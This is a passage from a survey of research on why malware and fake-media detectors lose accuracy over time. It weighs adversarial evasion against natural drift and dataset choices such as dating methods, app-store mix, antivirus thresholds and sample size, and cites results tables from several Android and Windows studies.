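The newer snapshots did better in both cases, but they had trained on other fakes from the same families of generators. The comparison therefore shows how much BitMind gained by adding those generators. Only the November scores measure how a snapshot handles a generator it had never met. The snapshots may also differ in design, and Miyachi and Uys did not retrain one design on older and newer data to separate the effect of design from that of training data. The test also cannot show that the November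 snapshot had declined, because it includes no score for that snapshot on fakes from its own time.

In a second test, they ran the April snapshots on fakes that participants submitted to the contest between late June and 8 July 2026, about ten to twelve weeks after the snapshots' release.

| Week of 2026 | Fake images caught | Fake videos caught |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| 27 | 92.0% | 80.5% |
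| 28 (first days only) | 91.7% | 81.4% |

BitMind trained the snapshots before any of these fakes existed, so this is a test on later data. Recall hardly changed over the three weeks. But three weeks is very short, and the series starts more than two months after the release, so these figures wouldn't show whether the snapshots had lost accuracy in May.

The participants had a financial reason to fool detectors, and almost no archive contains fakes made under that incentive. But their reward depended on the detectors competing at the time, which by late June were probably newer than the April snapshots. The frozen snapshots were therefore probably tested on fakes made to fool their successors. How much this differs from a direct attack depends on how much the detectors had changed since April, which the paper doesn't report.

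The contest stream contains only fakes, so no false positive rate can be measured to accompany these recall figures. On a separate collection of 814 videos that circulated on social media in 2024, the video snapshot at the same threshold caught 58% of fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of real videos. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes.

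## How much of the decline adversaries cause

A detector's false negative rate can rise because malware authors evade it, because they change their programs for other reasons, or because they are displaced by competitors whose programs look different. A rising rate alone doesn't show which of these happened. Some developers do evade detectors deliberately, such as those in *Trident* who test drafts of their malware on public scanners, but these cases don't show how many of the programs a detector misses got past it this way.

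To investigate how much of the decline adversaries cause, researchers have traced a detector's errors to particular malware families and features, measured how much malware changes, added simulated adversaries to real data, and studied fields in which nobody is trying to evade a classifier.

### Tracing the errors to families

The simplest way to separate out the decline that adversaries cause is to compare malware with harmless programs. Botacin (2025), in *Malware Detection under Concept Drift*, plotted detection rates for the two classes separately and attributed the overall decline to changes in malware.

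Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, also looked for the malware responsible for the decline. They trained a linear classifier with Drebin's features on the first six months of a collection of Android apps from 2014 to 2018. To keep the work manageable, they included only the five largest of 177 malware families, after checking that the detector declined similarly on the smaller collection.

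For every later month, the researchers split that month's apps in half. They used one half to train two more classifiers, called oracles, and tested all three classifiers on the other half.

| Classifier | Apps from the first six months | Malware from the test month | Harmless apps from the test month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | No |
| Malware-only oracle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full oracle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

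The two oracles had similar F1 scores, so training on new harmless apps had helped the full oracle little. The original classifier fell behind the full oracle most abruptly in test months 25, 31 and 52, or about July 2016, January 2017 and October 2018. Nearly all the malware that only the full oracle caught belonged to the Airpush family in the first of these months, and to Dnotua and Airpush in the other two. The dates fit other results from the same archive. Dnotua surged in the McNdroid collection in 2017, and Drebin had its worst three months at the end of 2018.

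The first six months contained no Dnotua apps. When Chow and colleagues added some of these apps from months 31 to 36 to the original training data, detection improved greatly, although F1 still dropped at times. Much of the decline therefore came from one family that was missing from the original training data.

Evading detectors is probably not why the Dnotua family spread. Antivirus companies usually class Dnotua as riskware, which is software that can be misused but isn't necessarily built to do harm. One of the oracle's strongest clues for recognising it was a link to Google Tag Manager, a tracking and advertising tool. The link appears in 89% of Dnotua apps and 39% of harmless ones.

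Airpush is an advertising library that developers build into their apps. Some criminals have hidden malicious code in it, but many antivirus products also flag apps just for containing an old version, because it breaks Google's rules by showing advertisements in the notification bar. If a company updates a library like this, thousands of apps labeled malicious change at once without anyone trying to avoid detection.

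Chow and colleagues also tested whether families change over time. For each family, they trained a separate classifier on its early apps and on harmless apps, then measured how many of the family's later apps it caught. For Dnotua, they trained on apps from the first months in which it was common.

| Family | Later apps of the same family caught |
|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% |
| Dnotua | 99% |
| Dowgin | 84% |
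| Airpush | 51% |
| Kuguo | 37% |

They conclude that Airpush and Kuguo evolved. The evidence for Kuguo is weak, because a classifier trained on early apps from Dowgin, a similar adware family, caught 94% of the later Kuguo apps. Those apps must still have resembled software from 2014, so the early Kuguo sample was probably too small or too uniform.

The analysis also leaves out the 172 smaller families. The five families it covers are mostly adware and riskware, so its results would hardly change even if developers of targeted banking malware were constantly rewriting it to avoid detection.

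### Tracing the errors to features

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, split the decline by feature instead of by family. In their version of Drebin, the weighted sum includes a constant b, and the threshold is zero. The average score of malware at time t is therefore:

average malware score(t) = Σ over j of w_j · E[x_j | malware, t] + b

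Each x_j is one or zero, so E[x_j | malware, t] is the share of malware that has feature j at that time. The weights of a fixed detector never change, so the average score can move only if these shares do. Angioni and colleagues fit a straight line to each feature's monthly share and call its slope m_j. The feature's temporal stability is then:

δ_j = w_j · m_j

The sum of all the δ_j is approximately the monthly change in the average malware score. A feature with a large negative δ_j speeds up the decline. A feature's δ_j is negative when the feature lowers the score and becomes more common in malware, or when it raises the score and becomes rarer in malware. For example, links to Google's home page had a weight of −0.44, and the share of malware containing one rose by almost 5 percentage points a month. This feature alone lowered the average malware score by 0.021 a month.

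Angioni and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. The average score of harmless apps hardly changed, while the average score of malware fell steadily and dropped below the threshold after 10 months. Only about 100 of the 465,608 features had a δ_j clearly below zero. But they calculated the δ_j values from the 2014 training apps, so the values describe trends that had begun before the test period, and other features may have mattered later.

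They then retrained the detector with a limit on the weight given to the 100 least stable features. The original detector's recall fell from 76% to 29% by month 16 and recovered to 45% by month 21. With the tightest limit, recall started below 70% but mostly stayed between 50% and 60%, then dropped to 36% in month 22. The limit prevented much of the early decline, which is good evidence that these features contributed to it, but the benefit had disappeared by the end.

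Angioni and colleagues infer that malware authors were adding harmless-looking features and dropping suspicious ones to avoid detection. That would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary changes. Several of the unstable features belong to advertising software, such as RevMob and AdMob, and developers change advertising partners for commercial reasons. Malware also came to use DES, an old encryption method, less often. The researchers suggest that using DES made malware easier to spot, but developers of all kinds have been abandoning it because it is insecure. They acknowledge that establishing why these features changed would take further study of Android malware.

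### Whether the detector needs new features

If malware escaped detection mainly by using code and services that did not exist when engineers chose a detector's features, adding new features should help. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Is It Overkill?* (2023), using about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They compared a detector trained once, on the first three months of data, with two retrained every month on the previous three months. One retrained detector kept the 20,000 features chosen at the start, while the other used a new set selected each month.

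The fixed detector declined, while the two retrained ones had almost the same F1 as each other throughout. The one with the old features was slightly ahead in the later years, even though the number of different features seen in the apps had grown from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of its original 20,000 features still appeared in any recent app, but these were enough for it to match the other retrained detector.

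The results were similar for Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. New features helped only when a detector updated itself using its own predictions as labels, which were often wrong. They made almost no difference when the labels were correct.

The malware that the fixed detector missed therefore mostly had familiar features, but in different proportions. This makes it unlikely that new technology was hiding malware from the detector. The change in proportions does little to show whether malware authors meant to evade detection, because it could come from an author removing a suspicious permission, a new adware family appearing or an advertising library being updated.

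### Measuring change in the malware itself

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* distinguishes research on how malware evolves from research on how that evolution affects classifiers. Studies of how malware evolves can measure change without depending on any detector's weights or threshold.

Singh and colleagues did this for the three families mentioned at the start, Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient. An antivirus company supplied more than 3,500 samples with their packing removed. Singh and colleagues described each sample by how often each pair of consecutive machine instructions occurred, then compared every later sample with an early one from the same family, using cosine similarity:

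cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

A and B are the two samples' lists of numbers. The result is 1 if the samples use all instruction pairs in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. To check that the measure could detect gradual change, they applied it to versions of a malicious program called Agobot in which other researchers had switched on one function after another. Similarity to the first version fell steadily, as it should have.

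In the three real malware families, similarity did not fall. The samples formed flat bands, each at its own level of similarity, which suggests that several variants of each family existed side by side and barely changed. Retraining also made little difference for three of the four learning methods, which distinguished malware from harmless files about equally well with older and newer training data (99.8% and 99.7% for one of them). The fourth did much worse with the newer data.

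The five-year span makes this evidence look stronger than it is. About 1,550 of the roughly 1,900 Agent samples have one of three creation times, all within ten days in December 2008. Singh and colleagues think that the samples sharing a creation time came from a single program packed many times. For Agent, the study therefore mostly compares near-copies. In addition, the harmless files were Windows system files, which are probably much easier to tell apart from malware than ordinary applications are.

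Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia report the same flat bands for six families in a related abstract, *On temporal population drift in malware families*. They offer three explanations: the families may contain subfamilies that evolve independently, the change may be real but slow, or different packers may leave traces in the unpacked code. If packers cause the bands, the bands partly reflect how authors hid their malware rather than what it does.

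More recent work does find change within malware families. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) describes a method that learns readable rules for a family at different times and compares them. On six families, it was 92% accurate at detecting whether drift had occurred. But a detectable change does not necessarily make a detector less accurate. Botacin illustrates this with a diagram in which malware moves away from what the classifier has learned without crossing the boundary between malicious and harmless.

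### Why stable families and declining detectors are compatible

A detector can get much worse even if no malware family changes. Suppose it misses 5% of the malware from families in its training data and 90% of the malware from other families. If new families grow from nothing to half of all malware, its false negative rate rises from 5% to 47.5%. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) cites a similar distinction between drift from new families and drift from packed or modified versions of existing families.

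This fits well with Dnotua's role in the Android decline, and with the stability that Sophos found in most of the common Windows families it followed. But a new family may also be an attempt at evasion, because a malware writer whose program is now detected may rewrite it so thoroughly that antivirus companies give it a new name. Measurements within families would then miss the most successful evasions.

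Packing is a second possible explanation. Singh and colleagues argue that in the malware families they studied, the protective wrapper changed constantly, while the malicious code underneath changed slowly and independently of it. A detector that reads only the packed file could therefore become outdated quickly, while one that examines the code underneath stays accurate. Malware authors pack their programs largely to avoid detection, so most of the first detector's decline would be adversarial. The size of that decline is unknown because Singh and colleagues did not test a detector on the packed originals.

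How much of the decline adversaries cause depends partly on the detector. The same malware could cause a large adversarial decline in the accuracy of a detector that examines the wrapper around the code, and almost none in one that examines the code itself.

### Adding a simulated adversary

In a simulation, the experimenter knows what causes the decline. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated adversarial drift because archives can't show it as they strictly define it. They generated the drift in four ordinary datasets: artificial data, mouse movements of people and bots, phishing and legitimate web pages, and the digits 0 and 8, with one digit standing in for the malicious class.

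Each stream had 20,000 items, half of them malicious. For the first 10,000 items, the malicious ones came almost entirely from the original data. After that, they came from a program that had analyzed the classifier's answers to evade it. The harmless items came from the original data throughout, so there was no natural drift, by design. In a longer version with 100,000 items, the adversary attacked five times, each time after the defender had a chance to retrain. The table gives average accuracy over the whole stream.

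| Data | Fixed, one attack | Retrained, one attack | Fixed, five attacks | Retrained, five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 95.7% | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 97.7% | 54.8% | 97.6% |
| Web pages | 68.9% | 93.8% | 50.7% | 95.7% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 95.6% | 52.9% | 95.0% |

The averages understate how far the fixed classifier's accuracy fell. If it was about as accurate before the attack as the retrained one was overall, its accuracy after the attack was 44% to 53%. A classifier that passes everything as harmless would score 50% on these streams, so the fixed classifier must have missed nearly all the malicious items. In the longer streams, its accuracy stayed near that level. The theory of performative prediction leads one to expect this pattern of a single drop followed by steady accuracy.

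Retraining restored accuracy quickly, but this classifier received the correct label for every item immediately. Sethi and Kantardzic also tested a monitor that raises an alarm when uncertain cases increase and needs labels only after that. It missed the attack in all four short streams because the simulated adversary avoided items the classifier was likely to be unsure about. An operator relying on such a monitor might notice natural drift but miss deliberate evasion.

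The experiment shows how much damage a determined adversary could do, but it doesn't measure how much real adversaries do. The simulated adversary could query the classifier freely, and all malicious items switched to the new form at about the same time. Real malware comes from many authors, some of whom never test their programs against any detector. The experiment also can't give a rate of decline over time, because the length of the stream is measured in items rather than days.

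### Ageing and evasion together

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* tests classifiers against both real changes in apps over time and artificial evasion. It uses KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020, with one version recorded on real phones and another on an emulator. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on one year's apps and tested them on apps from every later year, first with the apps' real features and then after an algorithm had altered a few features to cause errors.

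Accuracy on the altered apps fell as the gap between training and test years grew. The rank correlation between the length of the gap and the loss was between 0.56 and 0.76, depending on the type of feature and the version of the data. The correlation alone doesn't show that old classifiers are easier to evade, because accuracy on altered apps also falls when a classifier gets worse at recognising unaltered ones. For features recorded while an app was running, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.56 even though the alterations changed at most 0.3% of correct verdicts, so ordinary ageing must explain nearly all of the loss for these features.

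The alterations worked much better on static features such as permissions, where they reversed about 20% of correct verdicts. But the typical success rate in later years was almost the same as in the training year (the median ratio was 1.02 on the emulator and 1.00 on real phones). Success increased in some cases, mainly for classifiers trained on the earliest years.

Retraining on all earlier years did not make the classifiers harder to fool by this measure. With retraining, the alterations' average success rate on static features rose from 22% to 26% on the emulator and from 18% to 24% on real phones. Vulnerability to deliberate changes therefore seems to be mostly separate from ageing. If so, how much adversaries add to a detector's decline depends mainly on how often they use such changes, and an experiment with artificial alterations can't measure that.

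The study reports only associations, not causes. The researchers altered lists of app features without building working apps, so some of the altered lists may describe apps that could not exist.

### Fields without an adversary

Classifiers also lose accuracy where nobody gains from fooling them, which is evidence against adversaries being the main cause of decline. *Wild-Time* (2022) tested models on six tasks of this kind, drawn from five datasets in areas including facial recognition, news and healthcare. On every task, models performed much worse on data from later periods than on data from the period they were trained on. The study also compared 13 training methods, many of them meant to cope with changing data, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

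A classifier can therefore lose much of its accuracy over time without adversaries, so a decline alone is not evidence of evasion. But the existence of other causes does not show that adversaries are unimportant in security.

It is hard to judge whether classifiers decline faster in adversarial fields, because the studies differ in their measures, time spans and starting accuracy. A drop of 10 points in a news classifier's accuracy can't be compared directly with a rise of 10 points in a malware detector's false negative rate. Results also vary greatly within security, from a spam filter that barely declined in ten months to an Android detector that became nearly useless within a year. Some of the steepest declines, such as those on honeypot traffic and on text from new language models, occurred without an adversary responding to the detector.

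The evidence doesn't support a general rule that classifiers lose accuracy faster in adversarial fields. Adversaries probably do speed up the decline in some of these fields, especially where they can easily test and change their work.

Comparing malware with harmless apps does not show how much of the decline evasion causes, even though both run on the same platform and developers of harmless apps rarely need to evade a detector. On Android, harmless apps changed more than malware, but their scores stayed low while malware's scores fell. Evasion could explain this difference, but malware can also go undetected because it lost a few telltale features without anyone intending to hide it.

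### What a decisive test would need

Comparing a detector's accuracy before and after deployment isn't enough, because operators often introduce a new detector during a wave of attacks that attackers would eventually have abandoned anyway. One spam trick, for example, began to fade before SpamAssassin had any rules against it.

The timing of a deployment must therefore be unrelated to other changes in malware. An app store could achieve this by training two equally accurate detectors that rely on different features and deploying one at random. The other would secretly examine the same apps without blocking any or revealing its verdicts. Both detectors would stay fixed. The table shows a possible result, with invented false negative rates.

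| Detector | At the start | After 12 months | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| Hidden | 10% | 22% | 12 points |

Natural drift, and evasion aimed at other companies' products, would affect both detectors, but malware authors could respond directly only to the one in use. The gap between the two detectors' increases, 13 points here, would therefore estimate adversarial drift in the narrow sense. The estimate would probably be too low, because some changes that fool one detector also fool the other.

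A single pair of detectors might differ by chance, for example if one happened to be better at detecting a new malware family. The store would have to repeat the experiment with several pairs, or in different countries with randomly chosen starting dates. It would also need labels from a source that doesn't depend on either detector, such as analysts who examine a random sample of all submitted apps. Finally, it would have to track repeated submissions, since 50 versions of one program from the same author would otherwise count as 50 pieces of malware.

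There may also be too few malicious apps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false negative rates of 25% and 20% in two separate groups, at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 1,100 malicious apps per group. It would need many more if most of the apps came from a few families.

Even this experiment would not show how much of the hidden detector's 12-point increase came from malware authors evading defences in general. Measuring that would require comparable groups of users with and without any protection, and no responsible operator would leave people unprotected for a year. As a partial substitute, researchers could record whether each missed program contains disguises that have no ordinary purpose, like the invisible comments that spammers once placed inside words. This count would give only a minimum, because it would miss evasions that look like ordinary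 software changes.

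## How the choice of data changes the measured decline

The choice of which apps to replay from an archive can affect the result more than the choice of detector does. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond the TESSERACT* by running five Android detectors on two well-known collections, Transcendent and APIGraph. Kan and colleagues used Transcendent's 259,230 apps for their four-year replay, and Haque and colleagues saw a detector's false negative rate double on APIGraph.

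Both collections satisfy the three TESSERACT constraints and cover 2014 to 2018, yet every detector did better on APIGraph. The table gives each detector's average AUT for F1 over four tests. In each test, the detector was trained on one year's apps and classified the next year's.

| Detector | How it works | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Weighted sum of static features | 0.88 | 0.72 |
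| DeepDrebin | Neural network on the same features | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| HCC | Neural network that also learns from family names | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| MalScan | Decision trees on the call graph | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA | Neural network on permissions and sensitive functions | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Each detector's result differs by 0.16 to 0.20 between the two collections, while the three best detectors are within 0.03 of one another on either collection.

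The choice of collection even affects whether malware appears to change over time. Chow and colleagues calculated the share of each month's malware that belonged to families already present in 2014. New families steadily replaced the old ones in Transcendent, but there was no clear trend in APIGraph.

They looked for the cause in five choices that dataset curators make: the type of date, the training and test years, the app stores, the number of antivirus products that must flag an app for it to count as malicious, and the size of the dataset.

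### Four dates for one app

| Date | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build date | Last change to the app's main code file | Authors can forge it, and newer tools erase it |
| Upload date | When the app appeared in a store | Differs between stores |
| Collection date | When AndroZoo downloaded the app | May be long after publication |
| First submission | When someone first sent the app to VirusTotal | Depends on who happened to send it |

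*On the relativity of time* warns that the same app may fall at different points in the timeline depending on which type of date is used. Transcendent uses build dates. APIGraph uses the dates when apps were first submitted, which *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) describes as the most common choice.

Build dates have become nearly useless for studying how malware evolves. AndroZoo's *Lists of APKs* says that the vast majority of apps from Google Play have a build date in 1980. According to Chow and colleagues, Android development tools released after 2016 erase the real date by default. A collection limited to build dates from 2014 to 2018 leaves out all the apps dated 1980. Transcendent's apps from 2017 and 2018 therefore probably include too many from developers who still used old tools or set the date themselves.

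Even genuine build dates can distort the measured decline, because malware can circulate for years. Chow and colleagues re-created the Transcendent dataset three times from the AndroZoo archive of May 2025, and three times, with otherwise identical settings, from only the apps that AndroZoo held when the original curators drew their sample. For 2017 and 2018, the 2025 versions contained more malware from the families of 2014, because malware built in those two years had kept arriving in the archive and much of it came from old families. Someone who tests a classifier on these years today would probably measure a smaller decline than someone who did so in 2019.

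Sorting apps by build date could also hide a decline, because it can put apps discovered later into the training data. Suppose researchers train a detector on apps from 2016 and test it on later ones, and their data includes a malicious app built in November 2016 that AndroZoo first collected in 2018. If they sort by build date, the detector trains on that app and learns to recognise it and similar ones. An operator in 2016 is unlikely to have had the app, so it is more realistic to sort by collection date, which puts it in the test set. The same problem arises if a developer backdates a 2018 program to 2016.

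Random errors in the apps' dates also flatten the measured decline. Suppose a detector misses 10% of malware in the first year after training, 30% in the second and 50% in the third. If each year has the same number of apps, and half of all the apps have a random date from those three years, the measured miss rates are 20%, 30% and 40%. The average is still correct, but the measured decline is half as steep as the real one.

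Dating malware by when it reached an archive exaggerates a decline if old malware unfamiliar to the detector arrives late. Suppose a detector misses 10% of malware every year, but in the third year the archive adds a batch of older malware from another source, and the detector misses 70% of that batch. If the batch makes up half of that year's malware, the measured miss rates are 10%, 10% and 40%, although no malware has changed. Researchers can cause such late arrivals. *Fast & Furious* (2022) found 37 samples in the original Drebin collection that reached VirusTotal only in 2013 and 2014, after the collection was complete, probably because the collection had been publicly released.

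*Concept drift and cross-device behavior*, a study of apps from 2011 to 2018, seems to favour dates from inside the app, because an internal date gave better results over time than a widely used date, which did poorly. But better results don't prove that a date is right, because a date that lets future apps into the training data also improves results.

Chow and colleagues also checked whether the dates of outside services could stand in for upload dates. They took about 430,000 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023 and compared, month by month, which apps each source placed in that month:

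similarity = apps in both lists / √(apps in the first list × apps in the second list)

If the two lists are equally long, a similarity of 0.2 means they share one app in five. The yearly averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.23 for VirusTotal's dates and from 0.24 to 0.76 for AndroZoo's collection dates. Allowing for a delay between publication and submission barely improved the results for VirusTotal's dates, which matched the upload dates of malware from 2023 no better than random dates did.

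They recommend using a store's own upload dates to model what that store receives. These dates suit an operator who wants to know what a detector will face next year. They are less suitable for studying how malware evolves, because an old program gets a new date when someone uploads it again.

### Lucky years

Chow and colleagues use the term "temporal luck" for the risk that a replay starts in an unusual year. The table gives the individual test results behind the Transcendent averages for four of the detectors.

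| Detector | 2014, then 2015 | 2015, then 2016 | 2016, then 2017 | 2017, then 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The training data are equally old in every column, so their age does not explain these swings. MalScan was the worst of the four in the first two tests and the best in the last, where it also beat HCC. A paper that reported only the last test could have presented MalScan as the most robust design.

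Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test from several starting years and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUTs. Drebin then has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06, while DeepDrebin has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A difference of 0.02 over four tests could easily be chance, so these results still don't show which classifier is better.

A more specific reason to distrust the results around the start of 2017 is that Transcendent's curators sampled the apps in two batches. They drew the apps from 2014 to 2016 in mid-2017 and those from 2017 and 2018 in early 2019. For the later years they also fixed the monthly numbers at 500 malicious and 5,000 harmless apps, whereas December 2016 has only 75 samples. The sharp drop that Kan and colleagues measured by early 2017 therefore falls close to the boundary between the batches. The change in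 sampling is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because LAMDA, which other researchers assembled separately, also shows a break in 2017.

### One app store is unlike another

In APIGraph, nearly all the harmless apps appeared on Google Play, but only 10% of the malicious ones did. Most of the malware (82%) came from VirusShare, a site where researchers exchange malware. The imbalance is weaker in Transcendent, where 95% of the harmless apps and 49% of the malicious ones appeared on Google Play. Much of its other malware comes from the Chinese stores Anzhi and AppChina. A detector trained on such data can score well partly by recognising where an app came from.

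To measure this effect, Chow and colleagues gathered 30,000 apps from Google Play and 30,000 from other sources. Half the apps in each group were malicious. The researchers trained each detector on 20,000 apps and tested it on 5,000 others, of which 10% were malicious. They ignored the apps' dates, so the results don't measure how accuracy declines over time.

| Training data | Test data | Drebin F1 | HCC F1 |
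|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Other sources | Other sources | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Google Play | Other sources | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Other sources | Google Play | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Harmless from Google Play, malicious from elsewhere | Same arrangement | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Harmless from Google Play, malicious from elsewhere | Opposite arrangement | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A detector moved from Google Play to other sources lost as much F1 as detectors lose over years of ageing in the Android replays. The last two rows show how much a detector can rely on the source. F1 was higher than in any fair test when each class came from its own source, but it fell to 0.08 when Chow and colleagues swapped the sources. That is less than half the 0.18 that flagging every app would score.

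If the mix of sources in an archive shifts over the years, some of that shift will show up as ageing in a replay. A constant mix can instead hide ageing. The detectors' false positive rates stayed steady for years on APIGraph but varied much more on Transcendent, probably because APIGraph's harmless apps always came from the same store and its malware mostly came from elsewhere.

As a remedy, Chow and colleagues propose drawing both classes from the same store. Researchers who use several stores should also report the result for each one, since an average over a mixed test set falls between the best and worst cases.

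### How many antivirus products must agree

Researchers usually discard apps that only a few antivirus products flag. According to Chow and colleagues, a threshold of four products removes more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one product flags. The threshold therefore determines which malware a detector has to detect, as well as how reliable the labels are.

Studies differ widely in how many antivirus products must flag an app before they count it as malware. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) lists studies that required one product, four products or half of those on VirusTotal. It also notes that VirusTotal changes the products it runs, so the same threshold can select different malware at different times.

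Chow and colleagues imitated the sampling of APIGraph with lower thresholds and tested HCC on the results.

| Products required | AUT, whole test period | AUT, last 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (original collection) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

With the original threshold, HCC did as well at the end as over the whole period, but with a threshold of two it did clearly worse at the end. A strict threshold may therefore remove the samples that would have shown the detector's decline.

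Some of the drop may instead come from wrong labels, because two products are more likely than 15 to mistakenly flag the same harmless app. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of two because earlier research found it to be the lowest that gives stable labels, but stable labels can still be wrong.

On Transcendent, the threshold made no clear difference. HCC's AUT was about 0.45 with two products, 0.46 with the original four and 0.50 with 15. HCC still had an AUT of 0.83 on the version of APIGraph that also required four products, so the threshold can't explain much of the gap between the two collections. The difference in app sources is a more likely explanation, though Chow and colleagues did not change one collection step by step until it gave the other's results.

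### How large a collection has to be

The APIGraph and Transcendent datasets each contain about 250,000 apps from 2014 to 2018, and neither team explained why it chose that number. An existing method called DADA calculates how many apps a random sample needs to represent an archive's general characteristics, such as file size and release year. Chow and colleagues applied it to Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, then tried two variants that treat malicious and harmless apps separately. The table gives the average AUT for F1.

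| Sampling method | Malicious apps | Harmless apps | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DADA | 206 | 26,741 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Representative sample of each class | 19,645 | 26,946 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| The same malware, with nine times as many harmless apps | 19,645 | 176,805 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

DADA's sample has fewer than six malicious apps a month, too few to train or test a detector properly, even though the sample looks large. The second sample has enough malware, but malware makes up far too high a share of its apps, which inflates F1. Chow and colleagues recommend the third method and released a sample built that way, Hypercube, which they acknowledge may leave out rare malware families. Herzog and colleagues used a version of Hypercube that runs to 2024.

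Drebin scores 0.43 on these newer apps, far below its 0.72 on Transcendent and 0.88 on APIGraph. The newer sample also uses a different type of date, a single store and a lower antivirus threshold. Any of these could have lowered the score, so the drop alone doesn't show that Android malware has become much harder to detect.

Few researchers have controlled for these choices. Chow and colleagues reviewed 527 papers and found 42 Android malware datasets, of which 40 violated at least three of the review's five recommendations. Only seven of the papers that introduced a dataset tested on more than one split of the years. Transcendent was one of the two datasets that violated fewer than three recommendations, so the evidence from Kan and colleagues' replay is among the more careful in the field, even though the data relies on build dates and mixes apps from different stores.

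### Windows programs from another source

Tests on Windows malware show that a change in the source of the data can matter more than the passage of time. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the EMBER and BODMAS datasets, which together run to September 2020, and tested them on four datasets from other sources with the same kind of features. The table gives the results for a LightGBM classifier.

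| Test data | Period | Malware missed at an FPR of 1% | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out EMBER and BODMAS programs | Up to 2020 | 2.5% | 0.998 |
| TRITIUM, ordinary malware | 2022 | 3.7% | 0.998 |
| INFERNO, tools for simulated attacks | Not stated | 13.5% | 0.977 |
| SOREL-20M, a very large general collection | 2017–2019 | 64.5% | 0.949 |
| ERMDS, deliberately disguised programs | 2022 | 90.6% | 0.550 |

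The classifier's miss rate was barely higher on ordinary malware from 2022 than on malware from its own datasets, but it missed almost two thirds of the malware in SOREL-20M. Vieira and colleagues did not trace the cause of that failure. They mention changes over time among the reasons for the losses on SOREL-20M and ERMDS, but ageing can't explain the SOREL-20M result, because the programs in that dataset are no newer than the training data.

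Adding newer data to the training set, in this case the disguised programs from 2022, reduced the share of SOREL-20M malware that LightGBM caught at a 1% false positive rate from 35% to 6%. A researcher who trained on one source and tested on a later one could therefore find a collapse or almost no decline, depending on which later source they used.

The same risk exists within a single archive if its suppliers change. Dates are also harder to check for Windows programs than for Android apps, because Windows programs have no central store with upload dates. Researchers often use the date of first submission to VirusTotal instead, but that date matched Google Play's records poorly.

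### Which findings hold up

The direction of the decline is the most reliable result, because researchers can test it while keeping the test apps the same. In the replay by Kan and colleagues, Drebin trained on apps from 2014 had an AUT of 0.51 in 2016, 0.39 in 2017 and 0.39 in 2018. Chow and colleagues trained it on the year before each test and got 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. The two studies agree closely on 2015 (0.72 and 0.71), so their versions of Drebin are comparable. Both studies used the same collection of apps with the same labels, so an unusually hard test year would have lowered both scores. Misdated apps may have made the newer training data look somewhat more useful than they were, but a gap of 0.24 to 0.41 is large.

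Fixed detectors also came to miss far more malware on the Transcendent, APIGraph and LAMDA datasets, while their false positive rates changed by at most two percentage points. The datasets differ in their dates and antivirus thresholds, so neither choice is likely to have produced this one-sided pattern of errors.

But the imbalance between stores may have exaggerated this pattern. In AndroZoo, about 95% of the harmless apps come from Google Play, compared with 30% of the malicious ones. A detector that has partly learned to recognise Google Play apps will raise few false alarms as long as harmless apps keep coming from there. Rerunning fixed detectors on apps from a single store would show how much of the pattern remains.

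Exact rates of decline change with the choice of data. HCC's AUT was 0.84 on one collection and 0.46 on the other for the same years, and a different antivirus threshold was enough to make a late decline appear on APIGraph. A figure such as "ten points of F1 a year" depends on the collection as much as on the detector, so an operator can't assume it applies to the programs their own system receives.

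Rankings of detectors are only slightly more reliable. Drebin, DeepDrebin and HCC had higher averages than MalScan and RAMDA on the two older collections and the new Google Play samples. But the order among the top three changed between collections, and with one choice of years, MalScan ranked above them all.

Many published comparisons use one dataset and one split into training and test data, so a new design's small advantage over an older one may come from the data. In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) found that a few dominant features can bias results on malware benchmarks, including EMBER. They also found that researchers often overvalue complex models, and that baselines as simple as a rule based on a single feature are a useful check.
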